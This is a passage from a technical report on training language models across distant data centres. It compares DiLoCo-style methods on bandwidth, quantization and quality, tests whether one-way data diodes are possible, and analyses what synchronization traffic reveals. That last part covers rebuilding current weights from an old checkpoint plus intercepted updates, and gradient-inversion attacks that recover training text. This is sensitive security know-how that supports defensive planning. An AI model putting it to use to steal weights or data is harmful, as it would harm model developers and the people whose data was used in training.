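| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits | 24 | 0.5 TB, in fragments | 360 TB |
| SparseLoCo, Covenant-72B settings | 30 | 0.027 TB | 16 TB |

Decoupled DiLoCo sends more data than the older methods because it synchronizes more often. Even SparseLoCo would send 16 times as much per day as the 1 TB of customer text assumed earlier.

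### How many bits training needs

Rounding seems to do very little harm down to about 4 bits per value and a great deal below that, unless the method makes up for the errors. Decoupled DiLoCo varied the precision of the outer gradients when training a 2-billion-weight model on 26 billion tokens with simulated hardware failures.

| Bits per value | Change in validation loss | Average text score | Average vision score |
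|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | baseline | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| 4 | +0.09% | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| 2 | +32% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | +83% | 37.3 | 0.0 |

SparseLoCo also uses 2-bit values but avoids this collapse. Its error feedback returns the rounding error to the buffer, where it can still influence later messages. Decoupled DiLoCo doesn't describe any such correction in its test. So a developer with a strong reason to reduce traffic could probably go well below 4 bits.

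Network engineers normally design long fiber links to deliver data without errors 99.999% of the time. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites exchanging updates with a hub over 1,000 km of fiber to see how much distortion and downtime training could tolerate.

Most of the findings come from a toy network of 22,000 weights. Using 5 bits per value raised its final loss by 0.4%, and using 4 bits raised it by 1.8%. Missing 2% of the rounds raised the loss by about 0.8%, which was within the margin of error. With 5-bit values, the fiber could carry three times as many updates as with 16-bit values. Tolerating more downtime increased the number of updates by only another 6%.

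Rounding errors can also accumulate. The penalty for 4-bit values grew from 1.8% after 40 rounds to 86% after 640, because the hub and the sites applied slightly different updates and their copies of the model drifted apart. The penalty disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded update it sent to the sites.

Reddy's evidence on training a language model from scratch is limited to one random seed, a model of 70 million weights and 340 rounds, after which the model was still far from fully trained. At that stage, even 1 bit per value did no harm, although the same code failed on the fully trained toy network. Each block of 32 values shares a scale, a number that sets their overall size, and corrupting just one in a million of the scale bits made the language model's training diverge. A link for this kind of training can therefore carry very coarse values, but it has to deliver the scale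 bits exactly.

### Quality compared with ordinary training

Longer intervals usually make the model slightly worse. In the 2023 experiments, raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by 2.9% while cutting communication to a twentieth. Charles and colleagues tried values of H from 1 to 300. Synchronizing at every step (H = 1) gave the worst results, because the outer optimizer doesn't work well when run that often. Above H = 1, the loss rose with H, but more slowly in larger models.

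The number of sites has a clearer effect. Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 2.4 billion weights at one, two, four and eight simulated sites, with H = 30 and 20 tokens per weight. They tuned the settings separately for each combination and used the resulting scaling laws (formulas for how loss and the best settings change with model size) to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion weights. The table gives the loss relative to data parallelism on the same number of tokens.

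| Weights | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Splitting training across sites clearly hurts larger models less. Two sites can do slightly better than ordinary training, but DiLoCo's outer optimizer also helps when there is only one site. At 10 billion weights, one site and two sites both reached a loss of 2.086 with DiLoCo, compared with 2.090 for ordinary training, so splitting the run didn't raise the loss or cause the improvement. At 2.4 billion weights, eight sites had a loss about 1.5% higher than one site with the same outer optimizer.

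The scaling laws may also be a little optimistic. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted separately for each number of sites imply that training across four sites should overtake data parallelism at around 4 billion weights, but it was still slightly behind at 10 billion.

DiLoCo works well with larger batches than data parallelism does, and the best batch size grows with the number of sites. Larger batches further reduce the number of exchanges.

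The Decoupled DiLoCo paper compares training with eight learners to data parallelism, using versions of Google's Gemma 4 models. The models had 2, 5 and 9 billion weights and trained on 26, 72 and 141 billion tokens, respectively.

| Weights | Text: data parallelism | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision: data parallelism | Vision: Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
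| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The team concludes that Decoupled DiLoCo matches data parallelism at every size. That is a fair conclusion for text, but Decoupled DiLoCo's vision scores are lower in all three cases. Longer training seems to close the gap. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the 2-billion-weight model scored 52.1 on vision with Decoupled DiLoCo and 50.6 with data parallelism.

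Going from eight learners to sixteen left the smallest model's text score unchanged but lowered its vision score from 37.6 to 33.6. One reason is that the outer gradients of different learners are nearly perpendicular, so the average of sixteen is only about a quarter as long as each one. The team corrected for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. With plain averaging, the vision score was 28.2.

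However, the Decoupled DiLoCo team reports that a DiLoCo variant tested in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) did worse than data parallelism during pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text.

#### Tuning and memory

Developers using DiLoCo have to choose the outer learning rate, the momentum and H. The newer versions add settings for fragments, delays and compression. Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate depends on H and the number of sites but hardly at all on the size of the model, so a developer can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

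Tuning in advance may still not be enough. Late in the Covenant-72B run, the loss stopped improving, and Lidin and colleagues had to lower the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. They also had to change the inner learning rate's schedule because fewer participants than expected had joined.

DiLoCo also needs two-thirds more memory than data parallelism for weights and optimizer data, because each site stores the old shared weights and the outer momentum. Streaming DiLoCo can keep just one fragment of this extra data on the chips at a time and the rest in ordinary memory. Douillard and colleagues (2025) estimated that this would reduce the extra chip memory to about 2% for a model of 100 billion weights.

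### Runs over long distances

Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reported training a model of 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Such a link is thousands of times slower than the dedicated training networks described earlier, but it could still carry a copy of the trillion-weight model in an hour or two. The run had eight learners, with three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. It was about as fast as the same run in a single data center because each exchange took no longer than one training step.

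Douillard also reported that the system was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. But the Decoupled DiLoCo paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the data-parallel run, and a developer planning a large run would have done so. The team published only the speed of the four-region run, not the quality of the resulting model.

A chart in the announcement shows eight data centers needing 198 Gbps with data parallelism and 0.84 Gbps with Decoupled DiLoCo, a 236-fold reduction. Both numbers come from a simulation in the paper's appendix, in which the model has 5 billion weights, each step takes one second and chips compute 95% of the time. The lower number also depends on compressing values to 4 bits. With 16-bit values, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbps, which is a 60-fold reduction.

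Even 0.84 Gbps looks too low, unless the simulation assumed longer intervals between synchronizations than the team's training experiments used. In those experiments, every weight was sent once every 24 steps. At that rate, with 4 bits per value, each of eight sites in a ring has to send about 1.5 gigabits per step, which requires about 1.4 Gbps. This would still reduce the required bandwidth about 140-fold.

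#### Training over the public internet

Other groups have trained larger models over ordinary internet connections. INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion weights, combined DiLoCo with 8-bit values and trained on up to 112 H100 GPUs at 14 locations ("nodes"). Consilience, with 40 billion weights, used a method called DeMo, which synchronizes at every step but heavily compresses the data it sends. The Covenant-72B training run was open to anyone with suitable hardware and was the largest of this kind when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026.

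Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. After every 30 local steps, each participant uploaded a compressed outer gradient to online storage for the others to download. At 0.22 bits per weight, an upload was about 2 GB, compared with 144 GB for the model at 16 bits per weight. A validator checked whether each contribution reduced the loss and left out the poor ones.

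Covenant-72B trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on 2 trillion. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2, but did worse on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3) and WinoGrande (75.9 against 80.4). The two models used different data and training recipes, so the scores don't isolate the effect of SparseLoCo. Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and was well behind the best models by 2026. Still, the run is good evidence that heavy compression can work on a model of this size.

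#### The gap to frontier runs

There is much less evidence for frontier models. The largest model in the direct comparisons with data parallelism covered here has 10 billion weights. Covenant-72B is larger, but its developers did not train the same model in one cluster for comparison. Charles and colleagues simulated only the bandwidth DiLoCo would need for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and not the quality of the resulting model.

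The quality gap has narrowed as models have grown, so size may not be the main problem. The effect of using more sites is harder to predict. Epoch AI's hypothetical run would train a model with 1,000 times as many weights as Covenant-72B, which should help. But it would also use 23 sites, and the Decoupled DiLoCo team saw vision scores fall with only 16 learners.

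## Can the exchange be made one-way?

Every method described so far sends data both ways between sites. If a secured site only had to receive data, a data diode could block all data from leaving it while a second site still helped with the training. Suppose the developer wants the finished model at a secured site, A, and adds a second site, B, to speed up the run.

### Cutting one direction at a time

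With data parallelism, both sites begin step t with the same weights, θₜ, and update them like this:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × [g_A(θₜ) + g_B(θₜ)] / 2

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients from each site's share of the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A needs g_B(θₜ) to finish the step. B needs θₜ to compute g_B(θₜ), and θₜ includes A's gradient from the previous step. So each site's next calculation depends on the other's last one.

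If only A sends, B can apply A's gradients to its own copy and follow A's model exactly. B could then test the model or serve it to customers, but it couldn't contribute to A's training because its gradients would never reach A. The developer would gain no protection, since as much data would leave A as before.

If only B sends, nothing leaves A, which is what a defender wants, but B gets no information about how A's weights have changed. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and an error of θ²/2, so that the gradient equals θ and the best value is 0. Both sites start at θ = 1, with η = 0.5. Over a two-way link, the weight halves at every step, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If B receives nothing and keeps computing the gradient at the starting point, it sends a gradient of 1 every time. A's weight then goes to 0.5, 0.125, −0.16 and −0.37, and eventually settles at −1. The error there is as large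 as it was at the start, and larger than if A had ignored B.

B could instead train its own copy and send the gradients from that. These would no longer come from the starting point, but they would come from a different model. With plain gradient descent, the gap between the two sites' weights is

θ_A − θ_B = (η/2) × the sum of (g_B − g_A) over all steps so far

and no mechanism pulls the two models back together. *HeLoCo* (2026), a method for DiLoCo with sites of unequal speed, starts from a similar observation. When sites train on different data, a late update reflects both older weights and a different mix of text.

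Without a return link, B could work out A's current weights only if it had A's data and repeated all of A's calculations, which would mean doing the whole run by itself.

The return flow can be very small, though. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) mentions methods in which the sites generate the same random direction from a shared random seed. Each site then sends a single number, its estimate of how the error changes along that direction. Such methods can make training noisier, but they show that the dependency rules out a return flow of zero without setting a minimum size.

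### How fast stale gradients lose value

A gradient is stale if the weights have changed since a site computed it. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (Shah and Sun, 2026) uses a standard bound on the resulting error. If L limits how quickly the gradient can change and each update moves the weights by at most η, then a gradient that is τ updates old differs from a fresh one by at most Lητ, so the possible error grows in proportion to the delay. If B stays at the starting point, its gradient at step t is t updates old.

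A short, constant delay can be nearly harmless. In *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*, Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) trained models with every gradient arriving one step late. For a model of 360 million weights, the delay raised the loss by 0.278 (about 32% higher perplexity) with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but by only 0.012 with Muon, a newer optimizer. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model of 10 billion weights with Muon and a correction for the delay, and it reached the same loss as ordinary training, 1.906.

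The correction works as follows. If uₜ is the update based on the gradient at θₜ, delayed training has to apply uₜ₋₁ at step t. By then it is clear that uₜ₋₁ would have been the right update one step earlier, when the method applied uₜ₋₂ instead. The corrected step makes up the difference:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − 2uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂

This correction requires the right gradient to arrive eventually. On a one-way link into A, B never receives A's later weights, so it can't compute a gradient at them, and A has nothing to correct with.

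Researchers disagree about whether DiLoCo can tolerate even one round of delay. *DiLoCoX* (2025) assumes that outer gradients change little from one round to the next, so using the previous round's gradients should do little harm. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues report that the delay makes convergence worse. In *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025), the sites keep slightly different copies of the model and never synchronize them exactly, but each site still receives the others' outer gradients every round.

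Longer delays do more harm. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (Jung, Shin and Lee, 2026) examines pipelines in which the delay grows with the number of stages. Dividing the same model into more stages slowed its convergence by a factor of up to 5.81. Basis rotation recovers much of the loss, but it also requires gradients to be sent back.

Shah and Sun tested delays of several DiLoCo rounds on a model of 25 million weights. With DiLoCo's usual outer optimizer, the loss was 8.0 without delay, 85 with a delay of 4 rounds and 488 with a delay of 16. Random guessing gives about 10.8, so even the undelayed model had barely begun to learn, and the exact figures are little guide to a serious run. Their own optimizer reduces the influence of late outer gradients. At its default settings, an outer gradient counts for 17% as much as a fresh one when it is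 8 rounds old, 2% when it is 16 rounds old, and nothing from 32 rounds on.

Ignoring old gradients also has support in theory. Maranjyan, Tyurin and Richtárik (2025), in *Ringmaster ASGD*, proved that an algorithm can achieve the best possible guarantee on training time if it discards every gradient that is R or more updates old, for a suitable R. Old gradients, they argue, add no useful information and can do harm. The number of updates their guarantee requires is

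K = 8RLD/ε + 16σ²LD/ε²

where D is how far the starting loss lies above the lowest possible one, σ² is the noise in the gradients, and ε is the target for the average squared size of the gradient (near zero at a minimum).

If A used everything that B sent from the starting point, R would have to be at least as large as K. The formula can then hold only if ε is greater than 8LD, and the starting weights already meet a target that loose. The formula therefore guarantees nothing useful, though this doesn't prove that training would fail. With a sensible R, the algorithm would soon discard everything from B, and A would train alone.

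### Pipelines and central synchronizers

In pipeline parallelism, the dependency lies within a single step. Suppose B holds the early layers and A the late ones. If h stands for the activations that B sends and ℓ for the loss that A computes from them, the chain rule gives the gradient for B's weights:

∂ℓ/∂θ_B = ∂ℓ/∂h × ∂h/∂θ_B

B can compute the second factor by itself, but the first depends on A's layers. If a diode let data flow only from B to A, B's layers would stay at their starting values while A trained the late layers on top of them. If it let data flow only from A to B, A would receive no activations, and neither site could train.

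Asynchronous pipelines only remove the waiting. A stage starts its next piece of work before the gradient for the previous one has come back. In the K-stage design Jung and colleagues analyze, stage k receives its gradient K − k updates late, so the delay affects the earliest layers most.

Some schedules send activations both ways even in the forward pass. Li and colleagues report that in the schedule Meta uses, each group of chips holds several separate blocks of layers, and the last group passes its output back to the first, which then begins its next block.

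A central synchronizer, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, removes most of the direct traffic between learners, but the exchange still runs both ways. In the experiments reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, each learner sent one fragment of the model and received another at every step. Site A has to send fragments out wherever the synchronizer is placed. If it is at A, merged fragments have to go to B, and if it is at B or a third site, A has to send its own fragments there.

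Cutting only a learner's return path would also give that learner too much influence. The synchronizer gives a learner more influence the more text it has processed since it last received a fragment, and this count never resets for a learner that receives nothing. After 240 steps, that learner would have about ten times the influence of an equally fast learner that is updated every 24 steps, even though its weights would be the most out of date.

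### Two one-way links

A developer could install two diodes between the sites, one in each direction, but together they would form a two-way channel. Egress from A would no longer be zero, and an intruder there could receive instructions over the incoming link and send weights over the outgoing one.

Separate links still have some value because data can leave only over the outgoing one, which gives defenders a single path to limit and inspect.

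With three or more sites, no pair needs a two-way connection. For example, a ring all-reduce works if A sends only to B, B only to C, and C only to A. Joint training does require a route from every site to every other, possibly through intermediate sites, so every site needs at least one outgoing link and one incoming link.

### Training separately and merging once

Sites can avoid the continuing exchange by training separately from the same starting model and merging the results at the end. The simplest version is one-shot averaging, in which each site sends its final weights once and the receiving site averages them. This is DiLoCo with one very long round and no outer momentum.

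In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained one shared model, then made eight copies and trained each on a different kind of text, such as web pages or US court opinions. They tested both averaging the copies' weights and a more flexible method, which keeps all eight copies and combines their predictions. The models below had 1.3 billion weights each. Every method used the same number of updates, and where copies were trained separately, half of those updates went to the shared model.

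| Method | Perplexity on the training subjects |
|---|---|
| Joint training | 14.2 |
| Equal average of the weights | 18.0 |
| Average weighted for each subject | 13.4 |
| Combined predictions of all copies | 13.0 |

The two better results have drawbacks. The weighted average produces a different model for each subject, and combining predictions requires running several models with 10.4 billion weights in total. The equal average produces a single general-purpose model, but it did clearly worse than joint training.

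Dividing the text by subject also matters. When Li, Gururangan and colleagues divided it at random, the combined predictions had a perplexity of 17.4, worse than that of joint training. A developer who wants a second site only for its electric power would still have to divide the data by subject.

The copies also need a partly trained starting point. Without a shared training phase, averaging gave perplexities in the thousands, even though all copies began with the same random weights. Averaging worked best when the shared phase took about 60–70% of the updates. Combining predictions worked best at 40–60%, though 10% already helped considerably.

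This limits how much time a second site can save. If A trains the shared model alone for half of the total work and two equally fast sites then split the rest, the run takes 75% as long as it would at one site. Joint training could reduce that figure to close to 50%.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines the copies into one mixture-of-experts model. It keeps the blocks that differ most in purpose as separate experts, averages the remaining weights, and adds a final round of training in which the model learns which expert to use. This round trains all the parts together, but it can run entirely at A if A has the computing power and the data.

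#### FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), avoids the final joint round. Its purpose is to let organizations contribute to a model without sharing their data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe the procedure:

1. Ai2 trains a public model of 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens and gives a copy to every participant.
2. Each participant adds a second expert next to the public one and trains it on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The public expert and the layers that all experts share stay fixed, so each new expert learns to work alongside the same partner.
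3. Each participant also trains a short list of numbers, the router embedding, that indicates which text its expert should handle.
4. Ai2 collects the experts and router embeddings and joins them into one model. It can also tune the router briefly on public data.

A test with four experts, covering general text, mathematics, educational text and code, compared this with other methods.

| Model | Average score |
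|---|---|
| Public starting model | 36.9 |
| Equal average of the weights | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without the fixed partner in step 2 | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo scored 1.5 points higher than joint training with the same computation, but clearly lower when joint training could use all the data. The test used only 100 questions per task, so the 1.5-point lead may not be meaningful. The shared phase accounted for about 70% of all training tokens in the full version, which has eight experts and 37 billion weights. The results are therefore better evidence about extending a trained model at several sites than about training one from scratch.

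#### What crosses the boundary

If A trains the starting model, A has to send it out once, because B can't train a compatible part without it. In FlexOlmo, the starting model is 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, and each finished expert that comes back is about 9 GB. In the trillion-weight example, A would send 2 TB, which would take two days under a cap of 1 TB per day. After that, A only needs to receive.

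A could even send nothing out from the beginning if the starting model were public or came from B. A diode pointing into A would then be enough. But B would hold a model that had already been through much of its training, so the diode would protect only what A added later and the merged result.

Repeating the process brings back the outgoing traffic. In a larger experiment with 64 subjects, Li, Gururangan and colleagues trained four groups of models in turn and started each new group from averages of the earlier ones. If A does the averaging, every new group at B requires another transfer out of A. With enough repetitions, the procedure becomes much like DiLoCo.

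Joint training therefore needs traffic in both directions. Throughout the run, each site must send results that change the shared model and receive the other sites' changes, directly or through intermediaries. If the sites instead train separate parts to be merged later, each site only needs to have the starting model and send its finished part once to the site that combines them.

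## What could be reconstructed from the traffic?

According to AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job*, the traffic between machines that train a model together usually consists of information about the model, such as its weights, rather than the training dataset. Some methods send the weights themselves, while others send only changes to them. Even with only the changes, someone who has an old copy of the weights can bring it up to date.

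### What each flow contains

If an observer can read unencrypted traffic between two sites, fully sharded data parallelism reveals the most, because the current weights cross the link. If each site holds half the model, the observer can get half of it by reading one direction and all of it by reading both, without needing an earlier copy.

With hybrid sharding, only gradients pass between sites, and they show how the weights should change but not what the weights are. Someone intercepting the traffic may have to read it in both directions to get even the full gradient. In the earlier three-weight example, site A sent the finished averages for the first two weights to site B, and B sent the third to A.

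Adding sites doesn't make a single link much less revealing. In a ring of 23 sites, each link carries 22 of every 23 finished averages, counting both directions.

DiLoCo's outer gradients already include the effect of the inner optimizer, so they are easier to apply to an old copy of the weights than ordinary gradients are.

With Decoupled DiLoCo, what the traffic contains depends on where the central synchronizer runs. If it runs at a different site from a learner, the 24 fragments that the learner sends and gets back add up to a whole model in each direction every 24 steps, or every two minutes at 5 seconds per step. If each site hosts its own part of the synchronizer, only outer gradients have to travel between sites.

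The fragments an observer collects would come from moments up to 23 steps apart. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that weights change less from one checkpoint (saved copy of the model) to the next late in training, so the gap probably matters little at that stage.

A learner that rejoins after a long failure must receive a complete, current copy of the model. A developer can add learners the same way when spare chips become available. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tested this in a simulated daily cycle, with 4 permanent learners and up to 12 temporary ones. If the temporary learners were at other sites, another full copy of the model would cross a link between sites each time one joined.

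The activations and gradients that pipeline parallelism sends depend on the training text and the weights, but they don't list the weights.

### An old copy plus the updates

Training changes the weights by adding one update after another. If θₜ stands for the weights at step t and uₜ for the update applied then, the weights at a later step T are

θ_T = θₜ + uₜ + uₜ₊₁ + … + u_{T−1}

A thief who has an old checkpoint and can read every later update can reconstruct the current model. The copy would still lack any training that one site did alone after the last exchange, such as final fine-tuning.

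Engineers already use this equation to recover from hardware failures. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a full checkpoint occasionally and stores the gradients from the steps in between. The Adam optimizer can recompute each update from its stored gradient. A gradient takes up a third as much space as the full change in the training state, which includes the weights and Adam's two running averages.

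In *Checkmate*, Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the gradients directly from the training network. Separate servers started with a copy of the model and applied each gradient as it arrived. In a test on an image model with 60 million weights, the copy's weights and optimizer state matched the originals to eight decimal places after every step. In another test, they stopped the run at every second step and restored it from the copy, and the loss followed the same curve as in an uninterrupted run.

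Keeping such a copy takes far less computing power than training, because the servers skip the forward and backward passes. One server without GPUs kept up with 12 GPU machines training a language model of 6.7 billion weights.

This is strong evidence for the principle, but weaker evidence of what an outsider could do. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked the copy for an exact match only on the image model. They also controlled the whole system, and their training software marked the gradients that the servers needed. An outsider would have to interpret the traffic without either advantage.

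### What an observer of gradients would lack

An observer who saw only gradients would be missing three things.

Reconstructing the model from its updates requires the starting weights, because the updates only show how the weights changed. Developers usually start with random numbers, and two random starts have almost nothing in common. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared models started from different random seeds and found a relative distance of about √2, the same as between two unrelated lists of random numbers of equal overall size.

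Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, gradually reduces the influence of the starting weights. If the learning rate averages 0.0002 and the decay coefficient is 0.1, about 14% of each starting weight remains after 100,000 steps. If an observer applied the true gradients to the wrong starting weights, the error in their copy would shrink at the same rate, though the remaining 14% could still be enough to spoil the model. With DiLoCo, the error wouldn't shrink at all, because each outer gradient already includes the decay of the real weights.

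The second is the optimizer state. Without Adam's running averages, the observer would get the first updates wrong. These averages depend mostly on recent gradients, so later updates would become accurate, but the early errors would remain in the copy. An observer of DiLoCo needs only the outer momentum, not Adam's averages, and running a finished model requires neither.

The third is the settings, such as the learning rate and its schedule. If the observer's learning rate were 10% too high throughout, every update would be about 10% too large. This would cause little error if the checkpoint were recent, but a lot if the observer were following the run from the beginning. Developers may also change settings during a run. After the Covenant-72B team lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, an observer still using the old value would have made every later update 54% too large.

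All three are small or fixed compared with the traffic. The starting weights are one copy of the model, and the settings might fit in a short configuration file. Keeping them secret helps, but it is a weak defence against someone who has already broken into a participating site, because the training software there needs all three.

### Rounding and missed rounds

Rounding updates to 4 bits makes an observer's copy less accurate only if the sites apply more precise numbers than they send. If every site applies the rounded values, the observer sees the same updates that the sites apply and can follow the shared model exactly. Yao and colleagues rely on this when they rebuild a model from compressed gradients.

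If the sites apply slightly different updates instead, an observer's copy will drift, as the copies of the model did in Reddy's simulation. But drift also harms training, so developers already have a reason to prevent it.

With SparseLoCo, an observer can't see the changes that each site is still holding back, but those changes aren't in the shared model yet either. So the messages from all the sites together contain every change to the shared weights.

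Missed rounds do more damage to an observer's copy. In the earlier DiLoCo example, the weight fell from 1.00 to 0.827 in two rounds. An observer who missed the first exchange would calculate 0.960. This error of 0.133 is larger than the missed update of 0.093 because momentum also carries the first outer gradient into the second update. With these settings, a missed outer gradient eventually shifts the copy by seven times the gradient's size, and later exchanges don't correct the error.

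Bhardwaj and colleagues treat a checkpoint as invalid if even one gradient is lost, and they designed their network to prevent such losses. That standard makes sense for restarting a run exactly, but a thief needs only a working model, and a few missed updates late in training might barely affect it. If the observer later sees a full set of weights, for example when a learner rejoins, the errors accumulated in the observer's copy disappear.

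### What gradients reveal about the training text

As AWS says, the training text doesn't normally cross the link, but gradients can reveal some of it. Most research on this concerns federated learning, in which organizations train a shared model and send updates to a server instead of sharing their private data. In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han showed that the server could reconstruct some of that data. Their attack started with random inputs and adjusted them until their gradients matched those from the real data.

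Newer attacks on language models use the structure of the gradient. For a single layer,

gradient = Zᵀ × E

where Z has one row of d numbers for each of the T tokens, d is the layer's width, and E holds the error signals from the backward pass. If T is smaller than d, the gradient covers only some of the directions that a token's row could take. The rows of the real tokens lie within those directions, while those of wrong guesses almost certainly don't.

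In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) used this to recover text from the gradients of a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights. They tested small batches of Wikipedia passages, each up to 256 tokens long. Even after they added moderate random noise to the gradients, the recovered text scored above 70% on a measure of word overlap, while an earlier attack recovered almost nothing. Their method also worked on rounded gradients, so rounding alone doesn't reliably protect the text.

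#### Larger batches

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, tested larger batches. With 16 film reviews in a batch and a model of 6 billion weights, their attack scored 76 out of 100 for overlap with the original text, compared with 32 for the earlier attack. They still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews. The paper is inconsistent about which type of overlap score it reports for some of the film-review results, so the comparison between the two attacks is more reliable than the exact values.

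These batches are far smaller than those in frontier training. Li and Li cut each text off at 512 tokens, so 128 reviews contain at most about 66,000 tokens. The largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3 had 63 million tokens. If two sites shared it equally, each site's gradient would combine about 480 times as many tokens as Li and Li's largest batch. With a layer width d of 16,384, the number of tokens T would be about 1,900 times d, so the test that relies on T being smaller than d would not work.

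Recovering whole passages from a frontier gradient therefore looks much harder, though neither study tested it at that scale. The protection comes from summing the gradients of many tokens before sending anything. In Meta's experiments, each training sequence had about 8,000 tokens, fewer than that layer width, so a site that sent the gradient for one sequence separately would lose this protection. The hierarchical all-reduce that NVIDIA used avoids this by combining gradients within each site before sending them over the long link.

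#### Outer gradients

The closest evidence on outer gradients comes from another of Li and Li's tests, in which GPT-2, a small model, trained on short film reviews for several local passes before sending its total change in weights. The recovered text had a word-overlap score of 99 after 2 passes and 96 after 20, so taking many local steps doesn't by itself hide the text.

However, GPT-2 was trained on the same small set of reviews in every pass, whereas DiLoCo normally uses new text at each step. With H = 500 and half of DeepSeek-V3's largest batch at each site, one outer gradient would combine about 16 billion tokens. Adam also rescales the gradient at every step, which makes the total change harder to trace back to particular passages.

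Gradient inversion attacks also require the current weights. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation (2026)* lists full knowledge of the model's architecture and weights among their usual assumptions. An observer with that knowledge already has the model, so any training text recovered from the gradients would be an additional loss. With fully sharded training, the link between data centers carries both the weights and the gradients.

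#### Clues about the data as a whole

Changes in weights can also show what kind of data a developer used. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model before and after fine-tuning, then searched public text for passages that would have changed the weights in a similar direction. A model trained on these passages classified news articles with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random passages and 88% for the real data. But the method found a useful substitute for the real data rather than recovering it, since the chosen passages were only slightly more similar to that data than random ones were.

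*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the fine-tuning data came from each category. For GPT-2, the estimated shares were off by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for assuming equal shares. For BERT, another small model, the error was about 5 points. Using the real intermediate checkpoints didn't improve on the best results from the first and last weights alone. A stream of DiLoCo updates might therefore add little to what two checkpoints reveal about the data mix, at least with this method.

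Early checkpoints can reveal the order of the data too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* used changes in the weights for rare tokens to tell which of those tokens had already appeared in training. This gives a fingerprint for checking whether two models were trained on their data in the same order, but it doesn't recover the text.

### What encryption hides

Sound encryption prevents someone on the link from reading these contents. AWS offers it as an option for traffic between training machines and warns that it can lengthen training, depending on how much the machines communicate. Even with encryption, an observer can see the size and timing of the traffic unless the sites disguise them. For example, a 2 TB exchange every few seconds would suggest a model of about a trillion weights at 16 bits each.

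Encryption doesn't protect the data at either end, because the sites have to decrypt the numbers before combining them in the ways described here. The table shows what an intruder inside a site, or anyone reading an unencrypted link, could learn when two sites train the trillion-weight model. Weights and gradients use 16 bits per value unless the table gives another figure.

| Flow | Content | Size per exchange, each way | What it reveals |
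|---|---|---|---|
| Fully sharded data parallelism | Weights and gradients | 2–3 TB per step | The current model, if read in both directions |
| Hybrid sharding | Gradients | 2 TB per step | The current model, given an old checkpoint, the optimizer state and the settings |
| DiLoCo | Outer gradients | 2 TB per round, or 0.5 TB at 4 bits | The current shared model, given an old checkpoint, the outer momentum and the outer settings |
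| SparseLoCo | The largest changes in weights | 0.027 TB per round | The current shared model, given an old checkpoint, the outer learning rate and every later message |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, synchronizer at the other site | Fragments of the weights | 0.083 TB per step, or 2 TB every 24 steps | A nearly current model, with no earlier copy needed |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, part of the synchronizer at each site | Fragments of outer gradients, at 4 bits | 0.021 TB per step, or 0.5 TB every 24 steps | The same as DiLoCo |
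| A learner rejoining Decoupled DiLoCo | Weights and Adam's running averages | About 10 TB, one way | The current model and the optimizer state for further training |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and their gradients | 0.5 TB per step for 16 million tokens | Information about the training text, but no direct copy of the weights |

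## Can synchronization traffic be kept apart from ordinary outbound traffic?

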